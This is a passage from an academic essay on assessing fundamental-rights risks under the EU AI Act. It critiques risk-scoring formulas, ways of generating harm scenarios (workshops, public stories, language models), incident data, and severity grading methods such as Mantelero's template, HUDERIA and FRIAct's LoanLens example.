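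The definition of minimal risk also has odd results. Because the scores are added together, the best selection consists of every use with a positive score. A provider that withdraws a harmless use therefore no longer meets the definition, even though nobody's rights have suffered. The comparison also leaves out the option of offering no uses, so the least bad of several harmful uses can qualify as minimal risk. The 2023 version is again better here because it allows for a threshold of acceptability.

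The result also depends heavily on the order of the rights. With privacy first and public health second, the pandemic example scores 1 − 2 = −1, although Ferrigno and colleagues present it as an exceptional case in which privacy gives way. In the hospital example, they rank health above data protection when a life is in danger. That order would give the pandemic example a score of 2 − 1 = +1. Novelli, Governatori and Rotolo suggest that the order could come from the developers of the assessment software, the public register of AI systems or legal practice. Legal practice seems the safest choice, since developers could pick an order that suits their customers. But even an order that everybody accepts shows only which right comes first, and the chapter gives no reason why the first should count exactly twice as much as the second.

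Finally, the formula has no term for probability or severity, although the four determinants are meant to supply both at an earlier stage. A use that demotes a right in one case in a million scores the same as one that does so every day, and the (un)seriousness of the interference doesn't change the score either. Ferrigno and colleagues divide privacy into data protection, autonomy, confidentiality, dignity and control over personal information, and they treat the loss of any one as the loss of privacy as a whole. A court that sends one letter to the wrong address would therefore lose as many points as a court that publishes all its files. Robert Alexy's weight formula, by contrast, includes the seriousness of each interference. The chapter's "legal risk" is therefore not risk as defined in Article 3(2) of the AI Act, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

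Ferrigno and colleagues describe their rules for minimising risk as heuristics and plan a fuller formal model. This is a fair defence of the arbitrary weights, which they could adjust, but a weaker defence of a total that turns from negative to positive when somebody adds an unaffected right. An assessor could instead list every scenario that demotes a high-ranking right, without calculating a total. The five entries already contain the information needed for this list, and benefits to other people would not offset harm to defendants.

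### Can a provider choose the uses?

The search for minimal risk assumes that the provider can decide what people do with its model. The maker of the appointment system can do so by leaving out a function. But a model for legal texts has no separate function for predicting judgments, so a judge who has just received a summary can ask which side should win. The provider can forbid this in its terms of service or train the model to refuse, but the judge may then ask which side has the stronger arguments. A law student may have a good reason to ask the same question.

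Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, objects more broadly that the AI Act's model of risk assumes a defined purpose, a limited range of foreseeable misuse and a manageable distribution of possible harms. In his view, none of these assumptions holds for agentic AI (systems that act with considerable autonomy), and the Act's rules on general-purpose AI have the same weakness. He concludes that regulators must either restrict such systems to settings narrow enough for ordinary risk assessment or develop additional rules that treat sufficiently autonomous systems less like products and more like subjects of norms.

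Selecting uses to minimise risk amounts to the first of these options. It could work for a court that buys a tool that only searches case law. An ordinary chatbot is harder to restrict, and the "selected" uses would in practice be the ones its provider intends. The assessment would then depend on intended purpose again. Ferrigno and colleagues criticise the Act's reliance on intended purpose because it fixes the balance between rights in advance.

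### A record that assessors can revise

The five entries are useful even without the score, because they record why an assessor reached a conclusion. Suppose the assessor finds that summarising court files does not endanger the right to a fair trial, partly because the judge also reads the full file. A year later, a survey shows that most judges have stopped doing so. The conclusion about fair trials no longer holds, but the entry on data protection may well still stand. The assessor can also search for every other scenario that relies on a person reading the full file, including the one in the benefits office. With only a rating of "low risk", the assessor would have to redo the whole assessment.

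This makes the method better suited to unforeseen effects than to unforeseen uses, because the assessor can enter a new effect and see which conclusions it overturns. In an example from Ferrigno and colleagues, new data reveals systematic bias, and the deployer then has to adjust the system or stop using it.

With thousands of scenarios, a computer would have to do this checking. Novelli, Governatori and Rotolo recommend using transparent logical rules and advise against machine learning, partly because the assessment tool might then count as a high-risk AI system and need its own assessment. Two short publications from 2025 continue this work. The entry *17th DEON 2025* (2025) in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a three-page abstract by Ferrigno and Rotolo on a "semantic model" that links risk assessment to the promotion of rights. Ferrigno, Billi and colleagues (2025), in *Normative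 Risk Assessment in the AI Act*, introduce DLRisk, which uses a logic of obligations with exceptions to rank rights, identify the facts that cause a use to demote them, and detect collisions between rights and the context of use. DLRisk is meant to produce an explanation of the trade-offs that a person can check.

Such a program could find every conclusion that depends on judges reading the file, but only if an assessor had thought to write that feature down.

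## Who writes the scenarios, and how much they foresee

Someone has to think of a use before anyone can list its features or rate its harms. For a long time, mainly people who build or study AI did this. Researchers have since asked members of the public to write scenarios and used language models to generate thousands of them. Different authors produce quite different scenarios, so the choice of author partly determines which harms an assessment includes.

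### Workshops and corporate foresight

The simplest way to produce scenarios is to gather a few experts and ask them what could go wrong. But people have to wait for their turn to speak, and some keep quiet because they fear looking foolish. Structured methods give everyone a specific task. In a *Futures Wheel*, the team writes a use of AI in the middle of a sheet and asks what would happen if it became common. They write the answers in a ring around it, then ask the same question about each answer, normally stopping after three rings.

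For tenant selection, the first ring might include letting agents who no longer read applicants' letters. In the second, applicants have chatbots write their letters. By the third, all the letters sound alike, so agents choose by income alone, and people on benefits cannot find a flat. An assessor who considered only the first ring would not have thought of people on benefits.

In *empathy mapping*, the team starts by choosing a person the system affects, then writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. It is well suited to identifying harms to people who never use the system, such as a claimant at a benefits office.

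Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested whether AI helps teams that use such methods. In ten workshops, 54 participants assessed a companion chatbot and an application that allocates kidneys for transplant, some with help from AI and some without. The help improved the assessments of the chatbot but made little difference for kidney allocation, which the researchers attribute to the expertise that the medical case demands. They may be right, but the two uses also differ in other ways, including their level of risk under the AI Act. Participants used the AI less while thinking up harms than later, when they grouped the harms and looked for remedies.

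Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should find out how their activities could harm people's rights and act on the results, a process known as human rights due diligence. BSR, a consultancy and business network, explains in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* that a human rights assessment covers potential harms as well as actual ones. BSR's *Are You Prepared for the Future of Business and Human Rights?* recommends using future scenarios to find the potential ones. CSR.dk's *Four Reflections on the Human Rights Implications of Artificial Intelligence* proposes combining scenarios with human rights assessment for AI, and adds that nobody seemed to have tried this since the UN published its principles. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) sets out a sequence of steps, from identifying impacts and consulting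 the people affected to setting priorities and choosing a response.

Each approach could make up for the other's weakness. A Futures Wheel begins with the technology, so a right comes up only if somebody thinks of a consequence that affects it. An assessor who begins with rights can go through the Charter article by article and ask who might lose each right, but may struggle to imagine how. It would make sense to do both and then check which articles still have no scenario.

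### Stories by members of the public

Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, studied general-purpose chatbots because these have no fixed purpose for experts to assess. They recruited 135 people in the United States through an online panel and told them what chatbots can and cannot do. Each participant then wrote a short story, with a setting, characters and a plot, about a chatbot's future impact, good or bad, and afterwards explained why this impact mattered to them. The researchers excluded 15 people who wrote about something else. Another 14 withdrew after the researchers asked about their stories, which a detection program had flagged as probably machine-written. That left 106 stories.

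Almost half of the stories (51) were set in private life, where chatbots planned diets, arranged appointments or gave dating advice. Another 21 concerned business, 15 creative work, 9 medicine and 6 education. The writers were fairly optimistic about individuals, with 47 stories including a benefit to a person and 40 a harm. Only 5 stories included a benefit to society as a whole, while 26 included a harm to it.

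Most of the writers worried about harms from chatbots that work as intended, not from malfunctions. They described people who lose skills, withdraw from others or come to depend on a few large companies. An engineer who looks for faults could easily miss these harms. Kieslich and colleagues argue that laws such as the AI Act concentrate on making the technology safe and therefore do not address much of what people fear.

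The researchers also pay attention to the "long tail" of impacts that only one or two writers mention. One participant expected chatbots to make people abandon religion, and another thought they could help people with ADHD organise their day. A good idea is useful in a search for unforeseen effects even if only one person has it, whereas an opinion poll would group such answers under "other". The researchers suggest following these ideas up with the groups concerned, such as faith communities or patients.

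Nobody checked how likely the stories were to come true, and this was not the aim. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) explains that scenario writers try to describe plausible futures and regard prediction as impossible. This is reasonable, but it makes a poor scenario hard to recognise, because almost any story about the future is plausible to somebody.

Reading stories can also help people think of a wider range of harms. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2026) reports a user study in which participants who had engaged with fictional stories spread their answers fairly evenly over 17 types of harm. Among those who had not, privacy and well-being made up 79.1% of the answers. This suggests that people can think of many more harms than they mention when first asked, though a more even spread is not necessarily more accurate.

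### Scenarios from language models

*RiskLens* (2026) describes four older tools that produce ideas for a developer working alone. AHA! generates examples of how a system's failures could harm different people. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the AI Act's risk categories. BLIP collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. Farsight finds reports of past incidents that resemble what a developer is building, and suggests uses and harms that the developer can edit. ExploreGen comes closest to what the provider of a general-purpose model needs, because it starts from a technology and looks for uses.

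More recent projects are much larger. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, took 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. For each task, they asked the model GPT-4o mini for up to five ways an AI agent could cause harm, and told it to consider the agent itself, the people working with it and the wider effects on society. This produced 8,356 scenarios.

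The researchers then asked 45 workers from ten occupations to rate ten scenarios each from their own line of work. This covered 100 different scenarios, about 1% of the total. The workers' ratings averaged 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility, but only 2.96 for originality. A second language model rated the full set and gave 4.81 for plausibility and 1.80 for originality. La Malfa and colleagues suspect that the second model recognised patterns from its training data. They ask whether genuinely new risks might be harder to find with such models. This seems likely to me, because a model trained on text about existing fears will tend to repeat them.

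They also added 222 reported workplace incidents and 11 failures from an experiment with AI agents. These cases added a category, geopolitical and security risks, that none of the 8,356 generated scenarios fell into. But about a fifth of the generated scenarios described workers who gradually lose their skills or stop checking what the agent does. Incident databases tend to miss this kind of harm because it doesn't happen on a particular day.

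Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, compared a language model directly with people. They chose four uses of AI, which were a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that would connect people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. Six copies of GPT-4.1 mini went through a Futures Wheel for each use. The researchers gave each copy a different attitude, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", because without them over 90% of the final consequences were negative. They repeated this 30 times for each use, and runs averaged between 27 and 47 distinct risks, depending on the use.

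For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in the same kind of wheel, each working alone. Experts without AI named 7 to 17 risks per use, and those who could ask an AI for suggestions named 23 to 32. A further 290 experts rated the results without knowing where they came from. They judged 93% of the model's risks to be systemic, compared with half or fewer of the risks from people without AI in all but one case. This difference is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had told the model to end every chain with a systemic consequence and had defined the term for it. The raters also judged the risks named by people to be more likely and more severe than the model's, which matters more when assessing harm to rights.

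After about 20 runs, further runs of the model added hardly any new risks, but the lists were still incomplete. When Fröhling and colleagues showed the lists for the toy, the griefbot and the app to seven leading specialists, the specialists added 19 more risks. For example, a child might tell the toy about abuse without the school or the police ever hearing of it, children might grieve when the manufacturer discontinues a toy they love, and the app might steer women towards assisted dying where they have little access to health care. The specialists still found it easier to start with a list than with a blank page, and one said that a few of its risks were new to her.

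In a trial, a stronger model listed more consequences but left much the same gaps. GPT-5 gave about 122 consequences per run, compared with 81 from GPT-4.1 mini. With every model the researchers tried, social consequences dominated and environmental ones were almost absent.

### Rights and groups that are missing

Many generated risks do not describe harm to anyone in particular. For the companion chatbot, Fröhling and colleagues list the risk that trust in mental health systems "collapses nationally", and for the griefbot, the risk that courts are overloaded with lawsuits about avatars. To rate either as an interference with a right, an assessor first has to work out who is waiting for treatment or a judgment and what they lose.

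La Malfa and colleagues sorted their scenarios by consequences at work, and almost a quarter concern the employer's losses, such as a damaged reputation. Discriminatory outcomes account for 4.2%. None of the 15 main categories is named after privacy, free expression or fair procedure. Only three of the stories that Kieslich and colleagues collected concerned the law, and only two concerned politics. People evidently think of privacy and well-being without much prompting, but easily overlook the right to a fair trial or to an effective remedy.

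The people missing from these studies are easier to identify. Kieslich and colleagues say their panel excluded anyone without internet access or fluent English. The scenarios from La Malfa and colleagues draw on O\*NET, which describes jobs in the United States, so they may not fit informal work or labour conditions elsewhere. These studies recruited participants mainly as users, workers, experts or members of the public, rather than as people about whom somebody else consults a chatbot, such as the tenant and the benefits claimant.

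Who writes the scenarios seems to matter. Among the story writers, 59% of White participants described something undesirable, compared with 44% of the others. This surprised the researchers, because discrimination by AI mostly harms people of colour. Participants who had experienced discrimination at least sometimes were less likely to describe a benefit (39% against 51%), although this difference was not statistically significant. With only 106 writers, neither comparison is strong evidence, but both are reasons not to treat "the public" as a single source or assume in advance what a group will say.

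Affected people also know details that others would have to guess. The benefits claimant could have told an assessor that "on a good day" is the most important phrase in her file. Kieslich and colleagues recommend face-to-face workshops with vulnerable groups, organised with non-profit organisations, to reach people whom online panels miss. Fröhling and colleagues propose starting from individual experiences and building up to effects on society, and prompting language models to consider how gender, class and ethnicity combine. This resembles the compounding of vulnerabilities that Novelli and colleagues describe. But prompting a model about a poor woman from a minority costs much less than meeting one, and an assessor under pressure may be tempted to treat the two as equivalent.

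### Comparing foresight with recorded harm

For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of these sections were exact copies of others. They compared the risks developers listed with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with 869 real incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports.

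| Type of harm | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Bias and technical failure make up 81% of the risks developers wrote about but 51% of incidents. Both groups gave too little weight to fraud, manipulation and misinformation. Rao and colleagues think these harms are hard to anticipate because they depend on what people choose to do with a model. Unforeseen use creates the same difficulty for the AI Act.

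The comparison is a limited test of foresight because it measures how attention is distributed. An assessment needs good scenarios for the main kinds of fraud, whether or not fraud makes up 22% of its scenarios. Two distributions could match perfectly even if none of the specific predictions came true. Many of the incidents happened before the developers wrote their model cards, and some have nothing to do with general-purpose AI, such as the warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray.

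The incident records are also incomplete. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database contained 1,460 incidents, while a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD's monitor can count one event several times when newspapers return to it weeks later, but its totals probably still understate most kinds of harm because so many harms go unreported. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) also names reporting bias as a limitation of incident research. The letting agent's applicants, for example, can't report her use of a chatbot because they don't know about it. Slow harms rarely make the news, which may be why researchers' worries about society appear "overstated" in the table, as Rao and colleagues themselves argue.

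### What people do with chatbots

Researchers can also look for unforeseen uses in past conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examines conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In all four countries, personal use was more common than work, and coursework was about as common as work. The researchers first sorted the conversations into standard categories, then had a program group each country's conversations without preset categories. The second step revealed uses that the standard categories had hidden: health, translation, religious questions, earning money online and self-reflection. Conversations in which people mainly express themselves grew to roughly a fifth of the total in every country.

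Usage data can add scenarios to a list, as the example of religion shows. The American story writer imagined chatbots that replace religion, while real users ask them religious questions. This suggests a different scenario, in which a provider's servers hold thousands of people's doubts about their faith. EU law specially protects data on religious beliefs, and in some countries a leak could endanger users. La Malfa and colleagues could not have found this use with their method because they started from lists of work tasks.

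Usage studies would help providers find unforeseen uses, but would help much less with unforeseen effects. A provider could find the letting agent's request among its records, but it would see only forty letters and a list of five names, not who lost a flat. Providers also cannot observe models that customers run on their own computers. Reading private conversations to look for risks itself interferes with data protection, and the provider would have to justify it, for instance by showing that it examines only anonymous groups of conversations.

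### A proper test of foresight

No study appears to have scored a dated set of scenarios against later events. In such a study, each scenario would need to specify a use, a harm, a group of people and a period in which the harm should occur. Terms as vague as "social fragmentation" would have to be excluded, since almost anything could confirm them. The researchers would store the scenarios unaltered and, after a few years, collect reports of harm from complaints, court cases and surveys as well as the news. Assessors who did not know who had written each scenario would then match the scenarios to the reported harms.

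Suppose they found 20 kinds of harm to tenants and the scenarios had described 12 of them. The scenarios' coverage would be 60%, and the eight they missed would be the most instructive result. The share of scenarios that came true is harder to interpret, because somebody may have read a scenario and added a safeguard that prevented it. A fair test would also give each group of writers the same amount of time and compare their scenarios with a low-effort alternative, such as a list of last year's incidents.

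Researchers could begin with the 106 chatbot stories, which date from before 2024 and can now be compared with almost three years of events. Language models are harder to test in this way, because a recent model may have been trained on reports of the events it is supposed to predict. Researchers would have to use a model trained before the events, or wait to see whether a recent model's predictions come true.

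### Using a list that is never complete

An assessor who scored well on such a test still could not claim to have listed every scenario. A specialist whom Fröhling and colleagues interviewed spoke of a "curse of flexibility", because people can use a griefbot in too many ways for anyone to foresee the results. This applies even more to a general-purpose model. The list therefore still needs Kaplan and Garrick's extra entry for missing scenarios, and estimating the probability of that entry is a separate problem.

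But assessors also use scenarios to test safeguards, which does not require a complete list of scenarios. Car manufacturers crash their cars into a few standard barriers, although they know drivers will hit other things. Similarly, a chatbot that learns to keep qualifications in its summaries of benefit claims may also keep them in summaries of court files, even if no one has written a scenario about courts.

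*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) applies this idea to cases in which chatbots harmed people's mental health. The researchers identified patterns in real cases and generated 2,160 scenarios from them, keeping the way the harm came about but varying the people and circumstances. In each scenario the user's condition worsens from early warning signs to an acute crisis, so a tester can see how the chatbot responds at each stage. Even the models that did well had worrying gaps. Because the method starts from known cases, it cannot reveal a completely new kind of harm, but it can show whether a safeguard that works for one sort of user fails for another.

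Scenarios can also be used to examine laws. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), a language model writes a short story about harm from AI in the news media, as part of a method for judging how people perceive the effects of regulation. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) includes a second step, in which the model rewrites its story as if a certain measure were law, such as a duty on publishers to provide tools that identify AI-generated articles. A weakness of this method is that the model determines whether the law works in the story. The method is probably most useful when the measure fails. For example, if a new rule required the benefits officer to confirm that she had read each file, a realistic story would still give her a backlog, and she would tick the box after reading only the summary.

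This use of scenarios helps most with unforeseen uses that cause harm in a familiar way. It helps much less with cumulative effects, which a test of a single letting agency would not reveal.

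## Rating how seriously a right is affected

An assessor with a hundred scenarios has to decide which harms to deal with first. Most pairs of harms are hard to compare, though few people would dispute that a claimant who loses her sickness benefit is worse off than a tenant whose letter is stored on a chatbot company's server. Assessors therefore grade how severe each effect on a right would be. Legal scholars disagree about what the grade should include, and assessors often use the grades in calculations for which they are not suited.

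### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to do a FRIA. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), published by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, lists them as public bodies, private companies that deliver public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. AI for critical infrastructure is exempt. An ordinary private employer that ranks job applicants with a high-risk system does not have to do a FRIA.

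Under the 2024 text of Article 27, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people whom the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer sends the FRIA results to the market surveillance authority and updates the FRIA when circumstances change. The FRIA complements any data protection impact assessment the deployer has already done. The Digital Omnibus has since relaxed the rules somewhat. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists "greater allowances" for these assessments among the reforms.

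None of the six items is a severity rating. But severity is part of the Act's definition of risk, so a deployer who describes "specific risks of harm" needs some idea of how severe the harm would be. The Act does not specify a scale, although it requires the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to write a template questionnaire.

The provider of a general-purpose model does not have to do a FRIA merely because it provides the model. Suppose a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on one of the most capable models. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues explain in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* that the provider then assesses the model's systemic risks, while the bank assesses its own use. If the use is not on the high-risk list, only the provider's assessment remains. The letting agent therefore has no duty to do a FRIA. The benefits office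 is a public body, and if the officer's use of the chatbot counts as high-risk, the office will have to assess that use once the duty applies. Its managers don't know about the use, so they can hardly assess it at present.

### What goes into a grade

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, published a template for the FRIA in 2024. For each right, the assessor grades four variables as low, medium, high or very high. The probability of the harm and exposure, meaning how many of the people concerned it could reach, determine likelihood. The gravity of the harm and the effort a person would need to overcome it determine severity. The assessor looks up each pair in a matrix, a table that gives one level for every combination, and then uses another matrix to combine likelihood with severity.

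Mantelero regards these levels as expert judgements based on case law and the legal literature, not as measurements. In his later chapter in *The AI Act* (Mantelero, 2025), he recommends that the people whose rights are at stake take part in the evaluation alongside the experts. He also warns against leaving the method to standard-setting bodies, which he considers unsuited to dealing with fundamental rights.

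In 2024 the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a non-binding method called HUDERIA. Its variables are scale (how grave the effect is), scope (how many people it reaches), reversibility (whether those people can get back to where they were) and probability. HUDERIA resembles Mantelero's template but treats the number of victims differently. In Mantelero's template, a leak of a million people's addresses would have a higher *likelihood* because of its exposure. In HUDERIA, the number of people counts under scope, which human rights assessors usually treat as part of *severity*. An authority that receives assessments made with both methods therefore cannot compare their severity grades directly.

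In *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, Malgieri and Santos (2025) accept that assessors need expert judgement but object that experts have little guidance. They argue that words such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude" are circular because they restate the question of how serious an interference is. They see interferences as a spectrum from ordinary social contact to outright violation, and they propose evidence that an assessor can use to place a case on it.

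Some of this evidence is objective:

- *What the law says.* A right that allows no exceptions, such as freedom from torture, is probably especially important. An infringement also counts for more if the victim depends on the other party, as a patient, a pupil or an employee does. Fines are another clue. EU data-protection law sets a maximum of €10 million (or 2% of turnover, if higher) for breaches of organisational duties, and twice that for breaches of basic principles or individual rights.
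- *Reversibility.* Malgieri and Santos regard a discriminatory hiring decision as potentially irreversible, whereas an online platform can put right a late transparency report.
- *Duration and frequency.* Months of abuse on a social network are worse than a single message, especially if the platform ignores the victim's reports.
- *Scope.* This includes the number of people involved, the number of cases and the area over which the infringement spreads.
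- *Several infringements at once.* One act may break several rules.

Malgieri and Santos acknowledge that each way of rating seriousness has weaknesses. The European Convention on Human Rights mentions the ban on discrimination last in its list of rights, but nobody concludes that it matters least. Fines reflect blame and deterrence as well as seriousness. Duration is an unreliable measure because some of the worst violations are brief. Counting broken rules can also mislead. If a company fails to tell people that they can withdraw their consent, it breaks at least four provisions of data-protection law, but all four serve the same purpose. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that victims may not count their harm twice in such cases.

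The other evidence is how people perceive the interference. Malgieri and Santos distinguish the views of society, the affected group and the individual. An assessor can learn society's view from experts, surveys and statistics, but has to consult the people concerned or their representatives about the other two.

The benefits scenario shows why this evidence is more useful to an assessor than a bare scale. An appeal can recover the claimant's money, but it can't make up for the months without it or restore her home if she loses it over unpaid rent. The office has a special duty towards her because it is a public authority and she is ill. Every other claim that the officer shortened in the same way adds to the scope. The refusal affects her right to social security, and the misleading summary on file affects her right to an effective remedy. These rights serve different purposes, so it is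 fair to count both. A manager who thinks the harm is minor would have to say which of these points is wrong. An assessor can also use the evidence to identify a remedy. Here, a faster appeal would make the harm shorter and easier to reverse.

### A full rating: the LoanLens case

Cosentini and colleagues, most of whom work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, go further and turn the levels into numbers. Their method, FRIAct, has two parts. The assessor first answers a questionnaire about the system, in which each answer carries a risk level from 1 to 10, and averages the levels. Some answers stop the assessment altogether, for example that nobody can override the system's decisions. The assessor then grades the effect on each relevant right in the EU Charter, using these scales:

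| Grade | Intensity of the harm | Effort of remediation | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Negligible | Trivial | Rare |
| 3–4 | Moderate | Modest | Unlikely |
| 5–6 | Serious | Substantial | Moderate |
| 7–8 | Severe | High | Likely |
| 9–10 | Catastrophic | Nearly impracticable | Almost certain |

Severity is the average of intensity and effort. The assessor multiplies severity by probability, then combines the result, weighted at 70%, with the questionnaire score, weighted at 30%. A right with a score below 50 passes. Between 50 and 75, the deployer has to reduce or monitor the risk, and at 75 or above it has to reconsider the system. Cosentini and colleagues call the weights "of course arbitrary", say the thresholds are arbitrary too, and present both as a starting point.

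They test the method on LoanLens, an invented but realistic system for a bank. A conventional program gives each loan applicant a credit score. A language model from an outside supplier combines the score with the applicant's documents, and an employee can ask it questions before deciding on the loan. The harm is that the bank wrongly refuses a loan. This is the rating for two of the nine rights before the bank starts to use LoanLens:

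| Step | Human dignity | Liberty and security |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 10 | 6 |
| Effort of remediation | 2 | 2 |
| Severity (average of the two) | 6 | 4 |
| Likelihood | 1 | 1 |
| Severity × likelihood | 6 | 4 |
| Questionnaire, out of 100 | 31 | 31 |
| Final score (30% questionnaire, 70% right) | 13.5 | 12.1 |

Cosentini and colleagues give dignity the highest intensity because a wrongful refusal can undermine a person's sense of agency and worth. They give liberty and security a 6, since people need money for many of the services that make them free and secure. All nine rights score between 12.1 and 13.5, and LoanLens passes easily.

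The published reasoning makes the rating easy to check, which is an advantage of the method. It also reveals several problems. An intensity of 10 means a "profound, possibly irreversible impact", while an effort of 2 means that minimal corrections are enough. It is hard to see how both can be true of the same refusal. The average of 6 hides this contradiction, because an assessor who sees only the average cannot tell this harm from one rated 6 on both scales.

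Cosentini and colleagues give every right the same grades for effort and likelihood, and they justify both grades by citing strong human oversight. Oversight also receives the best possible grade in the questionnaire, so this one safeguard lowers the final score in three places. It may not deserve this much credit, because employees have to write a justification only when they disagree with LoanLens, which gives busy employees a reason to agree. Oversight also does little to reduce effort, since an attentive employee may prevent a wrongful refusal but does not help an applicant whom the bank has already refused.

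The low likelihood decides the result. With a likelihood of 1 and the same questionnaire, even the worst possible severity would score only 16.3. The bank would accept a scoring program that classifies just 80% of cases correctly in tests, so "rare" seems optimistic even if employees catch many of the mistakes.

The choice of rights is the most serious weakness. The nine rights include the right to marry, on the grounds that a couple may need a loan to start a family, but not privacy, data protection, non-discrimination or the right to an effective remedy. Cosentini and colleagues say the system could be biased against foreigners, women and people with disabilities. Of these groups, only people with disabilities are covered by a right on the list, so even precise scores are of little help to a woman whom the system marks down because of her sex.

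### Harm without a unit

Better scales would solve some of these problems, but severity is also hard to measure for reasons that have little to do with scale design, several of which Gasiola and colleagues discuss.

Many harms to rights are intangible. The letting agent's applicants would not notice her pasting in their letters, but they would lose some control over their own information and might worry if they found out. Some people also become more careful about what they write once they suspect that others are watching, and nobody can count how many letters go unsent as a result.

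People also perceive the same harm differently. Even property, which has a market price, can be worth far more to its owner than to a buyer. A young man with savings may see a refused benefit claim as a nuisance, while the claimant in the scenario depends on the money. Courts sometimes take perceived harm into account, but an assessor grading a scenario in advance has no particular person to ask.

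Other effects are many steps removed from the original mistake. If the claimant loses her flat, her children may have to change schools, and the assessor has to decide how much of this to attribute to that mistake. A bank could at least track what happens to the applicants it refuses, but the provider of a general-purpose model would have to trace effects on millions of people, most of whom have never used it.

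Even an assessor who knew every consequence would have no common unit for comparing harms to different rights. Economists usually convert different harms into money, which works well enough for property or the freedom to run a business. But in its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

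Courts nevertheless award compensation for such effects. Gasiola and colleagues cite *Bindl v Commission*, in which the EU's General Court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data had been unlawfully transferred outside the EU. They also mention similar awards for harm to life and physical integrity, and infer that the lack of a natural price does not rule out quantification.

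The award is weaker evidence of seriousness than it appears. A court that finds an unlawful harm has to name some sum, or the victim gets nothing, and a sum that settles a dispute need not measure how serious the interference was. The award also covers only one man's damage. If a website did the same to a million visitors, multiplying the award to €400 million would be a poor way to measure the harm to data protection, because it would leave out the loss of public trust and rest on the assumption that every visitor was equally troubled. Malgieri and Santos likewise consider damages too narrow a basis for judging effects on rights. A long series of awards might still show which harms courts regard as worse than others, which is roughly what a grade is supposed to express.

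*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) raises a deeper objection, that rights are hardly comparable with each other. On this view, human dignity should not be weighed against anything. Rights also support one another. If a claimant cannot find out what data an office holds about her, she is less able to use her right to challenge its decision. An assessor who grades each right separately, as in FRIAct, may miss this connection, while one who includes it in both grades may count the same loss twice.

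The objection is strong against a single scale for all rights, but weaker against grading how seriously one right is affected. Most people can agree that publishing someone's medical file interferes with privacy more seriously than publishing their shoe size, without knowing how either compares with an unfair trial.

### What an assessor can do with a grade

Gasiola and colleagues conclude that assessors can still grade severity on an *ordinal scale*, which ranks items without measuring the distance between them. They list several works that propose such scales or the dimensions to grade, including *Quantifying values* by Sass, Novelli and Zio (2026).

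With ordinal grades, an assessor can rank harms, find the middle grade of a group and count how many harms are "severe" or worse. A company can require a director to approve any use with a catastrophic effect on a right. None of this depends on the distance between the grades. Nobody has shown that the step from negligible to moderate is equal to the step from severe to catastrophic, but averages and sums treat them as equal.

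Suppose one harm is catastrophic but trivial to remedy, like the refusal in the LoanLens case, and another is serious and takes substantial effort. The five levels of each FRIAct scale can be numbered in many ways that keep them in the right order:

| Numbers for the five levels | Average for catastrophic harm, trivial remedy | Average for serious harm, substantial remedy | Worse harm |
|---|---|---|---|
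| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 8.5 | 4 | Catastrophic harm |
| 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 5.5 | 8 | Serious harm |

Each row contains the same judgements about the same two harms, so which harm comes out worse depends only on the numbers assigned to the grades. An assessor who wants to average grades anyway should at least try several sets of numbers and check whether the conclusion stays the same.

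Averaging also reduces the effect of a bad grade. When Cosentini and colleagues repeat the LoanLens questionnaire as if the system were in use, they add a section on ownership and control, which receives a 10, the worst possible grade. The overall result rises only from 3.1 to 4.1 because the 10 is averaged with six better grades.

A matrix can avoid the problem of spacing, since its designer can decide cell by cell what each combination means. The designer has to decide, for instance, whether catastrophic harm with a trivial remedy counts as high or medium severity. This is also a value judgement, but a critic can point to the cell and argue about it, whereas in FRIAct the same judgement is hidden in a formula.

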